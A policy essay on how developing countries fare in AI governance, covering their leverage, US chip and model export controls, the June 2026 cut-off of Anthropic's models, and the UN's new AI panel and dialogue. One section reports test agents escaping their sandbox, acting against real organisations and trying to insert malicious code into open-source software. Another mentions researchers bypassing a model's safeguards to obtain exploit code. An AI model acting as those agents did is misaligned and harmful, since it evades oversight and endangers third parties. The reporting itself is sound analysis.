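The paper's reasons vary in strength. The economic one rests on a fairly clear mechanism, but the one about manipulation relies partly on low literacy and studies of misinformation, which fall well short of showing that a Nigerian reader is easier to manipulate than an American one. Still, the list weakens the distinction between present and future harm. The paper cites reports of AI surveillance of journalists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and someone worried about that today has a reason to worry about more capable models.

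People can use a virtual private network to get around a national block on an AI system. So Abungu and colleagues want governments to appoint expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, and to form coalitions that press the leading companies and Western states while they are still developing the technology.

Whether such pressure would work depends on developing countries' leverage. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) identify four sources of it in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*. These countries may host data centres large enough to train dangerous models. Their workers supply human ratings, and their programmers can adapt open models, perhaps into riskier ones. Their governments can also shape multilateral rules, as they did on climate change and patents for medicines.

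Developing countries' sources of influence are weaker than they look. A company that dislikes Kenya's conditions for rating work can hire elsewhere, and it can also put its data centres elsewhere unless several host countries act together. A country that can adapt an open model can cause trouble, which may earn it attention but not necessarily influence. The record on treaties is probably the best evidence that developing countries have influence. However, the 2023 paper raises the possibility that they might come to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, and could then use the same influence against safety rules.

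### After the summer of 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AI agents being tested on a cybersecurity challenge had acted on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Out-Law News reports, and in the worst case an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. OpenAI disclosed two more escapes around the same time, and in one of them an agent broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

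In September, YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) went further, describing an Australian investigation into an agent that had read non-public files and written others to an internal government server. YAC News is a small outlet, so the claim about three continents needs firmer evidence.

Loss of control is now hard to call purely speculative. The Seoul ministers listed evading human oversight as a severe risk in 2024, and two years later agents were doing a version of it. But AISI had deliberately switched off some safety filters and given the agents open internet access, and it knew of no real-world harm. A failed attempt to plant malicious code is also weak evidence about the odds of extinction. Still, many governments that never signed a summit declaration run open-source software, and an attack on it could affect them.

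The incident also supports the critics' case. AISI caught the agents because its staff were watching a system while it ran, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard say nobody has to do similar monitoring for systems in use. A health ministry that bought the same kind of agent but had no security team might never have noticed the problem. For agents, the agendas focused on present and future risks increasingly both call for logs, staff who read them, and a duty to report what goes wrong.

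The old distinction still applies to the child-welfare model, which is not a frontier model. Tests for biological weapons or escape attempts would not have revealed that it missed a quarter of the children it was supposed to find. Someone has to pay separately for testing that looks for such failures. The network has chosen AI agents as a focus of its next guidance, and Kenya is the only African country helping to write it.

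## Who controls access to chips and models

To test an AI agent, a government needs the model behind it and chips to run it on. The US government can withhold both from most countries. American officials have cited security when using this power, usually with some justification. But a rule aimed at a Chinese laboratory or a hacker can also leave a Malaysian company without chips, or an Indian company without the model its product is built on.

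### What a US order can reach

According to the Scientific Panel's figures, the 191 UN members other than the United States and China share at most 10% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, an average of about 0.05% each. Most of that computing power is probably in Europe, Japan and the Gulf. The figures exclude small clusters and any that their owners hide. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

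Hosting a data centre doesn't give a country control of it. By the Oxford count, American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. US export rules also cover Nvidia's advanced chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the rules extend to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

How much users abroad lose when access is restricted depends on what kind of access they had. A university that owns its chips keeps them, though it may be unable to buy more. One that rents processing power from an American cloud company can lose that capacity and whatever it runs there. A user of a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers, loses the model as soon as the developer blocks the account.

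The orders come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. BIS can publish a rule that applies to everyone, or it can privately tell one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent these private notices, known as "is informed" letters, fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. BIS can do either without the consent of the country where the users live.

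### The chip rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers of access to advanced chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy them more or less freely. About two dozen countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused. They included China and Russia, but also Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, whose embargoes have nothing to do with AI. The other countries, roughly 150, were in the middle tier and faced a cap.

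None of the 18 allies belongs to the Group of 77, but the middle tier included wealthier countries such as Switzerland, Israel and Poland as well as developing countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. An H100, then Nvidia's standard chip for training large models, has about 15,800 TPP, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 chips. The American company xAI already had about twice that many at a single site in Memphis. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the cap, and a government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. These limits were more than enough for Malawi, but they would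 have ruled out most serious attempts by India to train frontier models without special permission.

The rule also favoured foreign owners over local ones. With a general authorisation, a cloud company from a top-tier country could build in middle-tier countries outside their national caps, as long as it kept no more than 7% of its computing power in any one of them. Microsoft would probably have found it easier than an Indian company to build a very large data centre in India.

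The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those willing to accept security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so the caps never took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and US partners had protested. BIS said the rule held back American innovation and would harm relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status. BIS formally removed most of the text only in November 2026, and it kept the provision extending US controls to foreign-made chips going anywhere in the world.

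The United States has since dealt with countries more individually. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there obtain advanced chips without a licence. The UAE is a member of the Group of 77, so developing countries can get very good terms, at least if they have money to invest and a bilateral AI agreement.

A rule that took effect on 19 November tightened access for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which are also in the Group of 77. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and the exporter reports the sale. American owners therefore keep an advantage even though the tiers have gone. Google, for example, can still bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian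 competitor can't.

The same rule covers remote use. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies from China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

### Pax Silica

A government can also try to become a trusted partner of the United States, which set up the Pax Silica coalition to build AI supply chains without China. Seven countries signed the coalition's declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to CIOL (2026), an Indian technology site. Qatar, the UAE and Greece joined in January and India in February. Canada, Taiwan and the European Union took part in early discussions but did not sign.

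Pax Silica had 22 signatories by the end of its second summit in June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 of them, including the EU. Seven of the 21 are in the Group of 77: Argentina, Costa Rica, India, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. None is African, although the coalition's work covers critical minerals and the Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt.

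The terms extend beyond trade to AI policy. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government that signs this and then asks the UN for binding rules on frontier models will have to explain how the two positions are consistent.

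The benefits to members are less definite. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but five months after the summit BIS put it under the new licensing rule alongside Indonesia and Malaysia, which The National does not list as members. The UAE has secure supplies, but BIS tied them to a bilateral agreement from May 2025, before the coalition existed. Membership may well help a country negotiate, but it doesn't seem to protect anyone from the next order, as India found four months after joining.

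### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend software against attack. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

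Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered even its own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

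Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said it repeated the work with less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they found the same vulnerabilities. If this is right, the order denied foreigners help finding vulnerabilities that they could already get from a Chinese model.

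Anthropic was defending its own product. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and argued that they did not have to.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic first restored the model to a group of US organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, Lutnick withdrew them for both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

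Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models, plus staff and computing power for testing them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. No foreign government appears to have had any part in the talks.

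It is unclear whether the order was lawful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick justified a restriction on every foreigner by citing a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. Someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A company sued on these grounds on 23 June. But legal doubts do little to protect customers abroad if developers comply anyway. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in June to release its next model first to partners the government had approved. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer skips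 the voluntary government review that a June executive order calls for.

The direct harm abroad was probably small, since Fable 5 had been out for three days and hardly any hospital or ministry could have come to depend on it. Governments had more reason to worry about the next time, which might involve a model their public services had used for a year.

### What India asked for

India raised the matter on the sidelines of the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, while both models were still off. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its IT ministry, told reporters that if India was to use American models, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". The request was limited to warning and continuity, and India did not ask for a say in which models the United States restricts.

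Krishnan gave two versions of the answer. In the news agency ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he said the United States would ensure that access is not an issue "for trusted partners". In Seth's *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (2026), he described an understanding that Washington would not cut off technology once it had provided it. The first promise lasts only as long as Washington regards India as trusted. The second is firmer but covers only technology that India already has. Krishnan also reported that American officials were considering reviewing models before release. A model that failed such a review would never reach India, and this would not break the second promise.

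Both versions come from the Indian side, and no American official seems to have publicly confirmed either. When Kessler spoke to Congress about his "tools" three weeks later, he made no exception for partners.

### The security case and the reply

The case for controls is stronger for chips than for the June order. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" in the administration's broad sense, presents the November rule as a way to close that gap. Smuggling is also a problem. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, passed more than $7.5 billion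 worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which Megaspeed denies. Officials who raided the company's Indonesian subsidiary found server racks with the processors missing.

The argument for controlling access to models is that waiting for proof of harm may mean acting too late, because nobody can undo a cyberattack or take back an answer a model has already given. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a clear law. But this doesn't explain why access should depend on nationality, since the Amazon technique would have worked equally well regardless of the user's nationality or intent.

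The governments affected in November mostly did not dispute the American aim. Singapore said it does not condone companies using the country to get round other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised closer checks on data centres, and Indonesia asked its industry what the rule would cost. Malaysia began investigating whether companies had re-exported chips, and asked Washington to clarify the requirements so that it could notify 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). All four want the chips and the investment, so their mild responses are weak evidence that they consider the rule fair.

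The US rule on AI chips describes Brazil and four other countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). But the Megaspeed affair was in Southeast Asia, and The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objects that the rule never explains why Brazil is included. The article suggests the reason may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém. Without a stated reason, Brazil's government can do little to address the concern.

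India has a better reply, which is that the danger is a reason for broad access. According to *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026), India's position is that countries need broad access to powerful models partly to protect hospitals, banks and public services from cyberattack. If Mythos 5 is as good at finding flaws as Anthropic believes, a hospital in Lagos needs it for defence as much as one in Ohio does, yet American organisations got it back first. Giving everyone Mythos 5 would help attackers too, but the shared need for defence suggests that a list of trusted defenders should include some from poorer countries, and that someone other than the US Commerce Department should have a say in who is on it.

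### What a government can do about it

A country could respond to a cut-off by building its own model, but Yadav, who teaches at a business school in Mumbai, advises India against trying to match frontier models. Doing so would require far more computing power than India has and a chip industry that would take many years to develop. Until then, a national model would depend on imported chips, so the United States could still delay the next one by restricting chip exports.

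Smaller models are a more realistic option for India. The government offers researchers and start-ups computing power at about 65 rupees an hour, which is well under a dollar. Yadav puts the world price at $2.50 to $3. The Indian-language models he envisions can serve farmers, classrooms and welfare offices without being the best at hard reasoning. But the state has to pay the subsidy, and such models won't do much to protect a bank from an attack that uses a model like Mythos 5.

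Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against being cut off. Anthropic's results with Kimi suggest that they may be good enough for routine security work. But a ministry that downloads one must run it, keep it secure and fix it when it fails. It also has no right to the next version, which the developer may decide not to publish. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Beijing offers them partly as diplomacy, so a country that adopts them may be replacing one dependence with a milder one. Large models also need advanced chips. If a company in Jakarta wants to host Kimi on its own new chips, its supplier must now get an American licence, a requirement that does not apply to an American cloud company nearby.

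Yadav would rather India use its market as leverage. India has more AI users and developers than any country except the United States and China. In a survey Yadav cites, 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 19% of Americans. Anthropic has a deal to provide Claude to 50,000 employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services in 56 countries, and it has a strong reason to keep such customers happy.

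A large market gives a country leverage over companies, but the June order came from a government. Anthropic thought the order was wrong and stood to lose hundreds of millions of users, yet it switched off the models the same evening. India can use its commercial importance as diplomatic leverage, as it tried to do in Washington, but Malawi can't. More countries can buy from several suppliers, but Yadav quotes Saket Dandotia, the founder of an Indian AI start-up affected by the order, as saying that diversification "buys time, but it does not buy independence".

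Small countries could pool computing power instead, as Schoemaker recommends. Several governments that each need a few hundred chips for part of the year could share one well-run centre and negotiate a better price. They would still need export licences. The November rule also treats linked data centres as one when it counts computing power for Chinese customers, so a regional network that rented spare capacity to a Chinese company to cover its costs could cross the threshold even if no single site did. The members would also have to agree on where to put the machines, since the host government could cut off the others much as Washington can now.

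## The United Nations as the inclusive alternative

Developing countries have mostly responded to exclusion by asking to move the discussion to the United Nations, where Malawi's vote counts as much as that of the United States. Turning that request into working institutions took about two years, and several of the ideas became weaker in the process.

### From the Compact to a resolution

The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. Sweden and Zambia led the Compact's negotiation. The last of its five objectives covers AI, after connectivity, the digital economy, safety and rights online, and data. Under this objective, member states decided to set up a scientific panel and start a global dialogue. They also promised partnerships to give developing countries training and wider access to open models, data and computing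 power, without specifying an amount or deadline.

In February 2024 the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), delivered by Uganda, called the first outline "balanced". Delegates often begin with praise, so the later statements of the Group of 77 (G77) are more informative about what it wanted. When talks began in January 2025 on how the panel and the dialogue would work, the G77 stressed the digital divide. A year later another *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asked for financing, capacity building and technology transfer, and for a dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation". The last request concerns who makes decisions. A June 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) gave companies and civil society "roles and responsibilities" alongside governments, but a small state is on more equal terms with Google when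 only governments can make decisions.

The final Compact weakened the proposed fund for AI capacity building the most. The UN advisory body had recommended creating the fund, but the Compact only asks the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take the recommendation into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. The Compact also weakened the proposed dialogue. The first full draft had called for an annual dialogue, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, and the advisory body wanted two meetings a year. The final text sets no frequency and places the dialogue "in the margins" of existing UN meetings.

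Costa Rica and Spain then led eight months of talks. The third revision, in June 2025, limited the text to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). It also asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats to lead consultations on a further resolution, on AI governance itself. Negotiators removed that request three weeks later, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Under the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead consult governments on "common understandings" to inform a review of the Compact. A General Assembly resolution would also have been non-binding, but it would have put governments on record about AI governance much sooner.

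### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

The Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates apply through an open call, and governments can nominate people. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 names, weighing expertise, discipline, region and gender, and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist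 from the Philippines.

The resolution promises "balanced geographic representation" but sets no regional quotas, so the limit on nationality probably does more of the work. Americans and Chinese can hold at most four of the 40 seats, although institutions in their two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025. (The limit applies to passports and employers, not to places of work. A Nigerian professor at Stanford could still take a seat as a Nigerian.)

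The Panel's job is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. Its findings must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no power to test a model or make a company hand over data, so on frontier AI it depends on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish. Bengio and Ressa have read the mandate strictly. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that Bengio and Ressa declined to make policy recommendations in the first report because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

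The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, works under a similar formula, but governments approve its summaries line by line. This process is slow and sometimes weakens the summaries, but governments cannot easily disown the findings afterwards. The AI Panel needs no such approval, so it can publish within months of its appointment, as it did in 2026. But any government that dislikes a conclusion can say it never agreed to it.

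The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alongside another UN event and alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society take part. It covers safety, capacity gaps, social and cultural effects, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight and open models. Its two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Delegates do not negotiate the summary, so it does not bind them.

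Both bodies must rely on existing UN staff and money, and on voluntary contributions whose donors must be publicly named. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries but does not require it.

Some accounts overstate what the two bodies can do. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a news item from their launch in September 2025, lists reporting on major AI incidents among their purposes, but the resolution gives neither body that task. Because both are limited to non-military matters, they also can't take up the supply of autonomous weapons to civil wars, a subject that worries many poorer governments.

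### The American objection

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, but at a Security Council debate on AI the following month, its delegate said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI governance. He argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation, encourages centralisation, and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also called a fixation on social equity and "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. He was therefore objecting to both the developing countries' agenda on equity and the Bletchley agenda on existential risk. At the same meeting, Panama asked for an international regulatory framework that would ensure equal access.

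The United States acted on its position on 12 February 2026 by asking for a recorded vote on the Panel's appointment. The Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote. The Secretary-General had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members recorded no position.

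The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, whom it linked to a state-owned Russian bank.

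Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, though two G77 members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not vote with the rest of the group. American allies did not side with the United States. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and other states, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. The United Kingdom asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. China asked them to make capacity building a "core issue".

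Taken literally, the American objection applies to a stronger body than the one the Assembly created, since a panel that may not even recommend policy can hardly regulate. The claim about competence is also doubtful as a general principle, because the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has coordinated the use of radio frequencies for decades with American participation. However, it does so under a treaty that the United States ratified, while the Panel is based only on a resolution.

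A more reasonable worry is that the bodies will grow. The dropped plan for a governance resolution suggests that some delegations wanted them to, and "common understandings" could become a text that other governments cite when they regulate American companies. It is harder to accept that Washington objects to central control as such, because American officials seem to mind it much less when they exercise it themselves. Nine months after the speech in the Security Council, a letter from the US commerce secretary led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

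### Geneva, July 2026

The G77 raised practical concerns months before the first Dialogue. In the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) of 8 April, Uruguay asked what had happened to the travel support mentioned in the resolution and whether there would be interpreters. It also asked the co-chairs not to schedule sessions at the same time, because many of the group's delegations are small, and a country that can send two people to Geneva can participate much less fully than one that sends twenty.

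In the same statement, the group said the draft programme omitted subjects including the proposed fund, the environmental impact of data centres and mining, and the effect of "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN phrase for sanctions that one state imposes on another.

The Geneva meeting drew 163 delegations, and 30 UN members did not attend. CADE reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The United States came after all, but sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

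Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Contributors were self-selected, so the submissions are not a representative sample. Still, the difference suggests that a forum's agenda depends a great deal on whether it is set by governments or by experts and campaigners, and most of the world's governments are in developing countries.

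Speaking for the G77 and China in Geneva, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group asked for permanent capacity building that goes beyond one-off training courses and strengthens universities, regulators and research centres. It also asked governments to put the voluntary financing options into practice, though this time it did not mention the fund by name. It wanted the Dialogue to help countries find partners and expertise, and it wanted UN bodies to coordinate better. The statement supports safe and trustworthy AI with human oversight, but it contains nothing specific about frontier models or loss of control and does not ask for any limit on what the leading companies may build.

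The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries based in Geneva, was more demanding. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes seven requests, including mandatory technology transfer, support for open-source AI and a real role for poorer countries in writing standards and safety evaluations. The Centre also wants governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that a country controls how others mine its data and shares in the proceeds. That could backfire, because a developer that needs permission and has to pay to train on Nepali text may train on less of it, and the resulting model will serve Nepal worse. A large country with many customers could probably get developers to accept such terms, but most of the South Centre's members are not in that position.

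It also requests "interoperability, not uniformity", meaning national rules that fit together without being identical. This is sensible for data protection but less obviously so for the common safety baselines that Guterres requested at the same meeting, because a dangerous model permitted in the country with the loosest rules can do damage far beyond its borders.

The dialogue produced a co-chairs' summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement. The first is that AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that persistent divides in computing power, skills and institutions decide who benefits. The third is that human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government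 or company can govern AI alone. Few delegations would be likely to disagree with any of these points, and none includes a sum of money, a deadline or an obligation for developers.

### Critics from developing countries

Three days before the meeting, two networks of civil-society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, had said they wanted much more. They could not yet judge the Dialogue's results, so they criticised the system it was joining. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they argue that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because communities in poorer countries supply the labour, minerals, land, energy and water but have no power over the result. They write that earlier summits failed to deal with this.

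As well as a seat at meetings, Southern civil society groups want the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", familiar from climate negotiations, to apply to AI, so that rich countries would have greater obligations than poor ones. They also call for a public computing facility, with a network of research centres that scientists from developing countries could use. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports that they also demand a binding UN treaty on human rights violations by companies and a moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons.

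The Dialogue could not have delivered most of this, because it cannot adopt a treaty or impose a moratorium, and autonomous weapons are outside its remit. The two networks presumably knew this and used the occasion to set out what they think governance should include. Their strongest argument is about companies. If a handful of firms own most of the infrastructure, giving every government a chance to speak does not change those firms' obligations.

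After the meeting, Santosh Sidgel, who runs the campaign group Digital Rights Nepal, gave a milder verdict in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (2026). He found the Dialogue important and useful, with many participants from what he calls the Global Majority. But he thought it paid comparatively little attention to countries with little influence over AI, and he heard limited discussion of the environment, a subject the G77 had asked for in April. He was able to attend because of support from a project founded by a research centre at an Indian university and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as civil-society groups.

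At a closed discussion that Brookings helped convene later in July, more than one participant called the Geneva meeting the first real chance for governments from the "Global South" to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. Both descriptions seem fair, given that 163 delegations met for two days.

### The fund

*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which the UN Secretary-General sent to the General Assembly in July 2025, sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable connectivity, hardly any computing power or specialists, and usually no national AI strategy, while tier 4 countries build frontier models. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

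The main proposal is a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1. Tier 1 countries have some computing power, a small pool of specialists and pilot projects in areas such as health or farming. The case for grants is that private investors avoid tier 0 countries because the returns are too low. A committee including donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess proposals. The report does not specify how many votes the recipients would have, so donors could still make most of the decisions.

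Most of the fund's early recipients would come from the 92 members that the UN classes as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. If the money were divided equally among all 92, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. That might pay for training, datasets and a small computing centre, but it would not bring any of them close to building a frontier model, and the Secretary-General does not suggest that it would.

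Raising the money is the harder problem, because every source has to be voluntary. One idea is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. A fund of $1 billion would need $10 trillion in transactions at the lower rate and $2 trillion at the higher rate. The report cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. In France, however, that charge is a compulsory tax. A second model, bonds that brought forward money for vaccines, depended on legally binding pledges by donor governments for 10 to 20 years. Both precedents worked because someone was obliged to pay, whereas the Compact asked for voluntary options.

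A summit on AI in Africa announced a separate $60 billion fund in 2025, and the EU announced €200 billion, mainly for AI in Europe. The Secretary-General warned that several such announcements did not identify the source of the money. He calculated that even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from recent international and philanthropic schemes.

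The G77 welcomed the report in January 2026, asked in April why the fund was missing from the Dialogue's programme, and in July asked governments to act on the options. At the July meeting, the South Centre was still requesting "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI", nearly two years after the advisory body recommended it. The UN marks only one milestone as completed, the submission of the Secretary-General's report. Donors may well have promised money for AI training through other channels, but governments had yet to turn the options into a fund that could receive contributions.

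### What a seat can change

The UN has largely answered the complaint about membership. Every government can attend the Dialogue, and a fairly small amount of money would solve the problem of travel costs. The agenda has changed as well, perhaps so much that attention to the risks from frontier models now depends on the Panel. The new bodies have made the least difference to access. Guterres called in Geneva for "locked-in access" for developing countries, three and a half weeks after the American order had cut off Anthropic's models, but neither body has a procedure that an affected government could use. India had taken its complaint to Washington, where officials had the power to act on it.

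The Dialogue also looks like the broad second track that Velasco and colleagues wanted to place beside a small group negotiating on advanced AI. It has wide participation and a development agenda but no power over frontier AI companies. Rich governments can now cite it when accused of exclusion, while still agreeing the rules that matter among themselves. The Dialogue's universal membership could then make the small groups easier to defend.

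Climate policy offers a more hopeful precedent. The IPCC's first report appeared in 1990, and governments adopted a framework convention two years later. Shared evidence helped poor countries argue from the same facts as rich ones, and the panel influenced what states were willing to sign even though it had no regulatory power. But the United States took part in those negotiations and ratified the convention. A convention on frontier AI that it refused to join would not cover the companies that matter most, however many other governments signed.

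Frontier developers have seats in one other UN-linked forum, the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva on 8 July 2026. Its members, about 44 in total, include executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia and leaders from countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo. Membership is selective rather than universal, and the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. A president can ask Anthropic about a cut-off there, but so far the UN has no forum that combines universal membership with any power over the developers.

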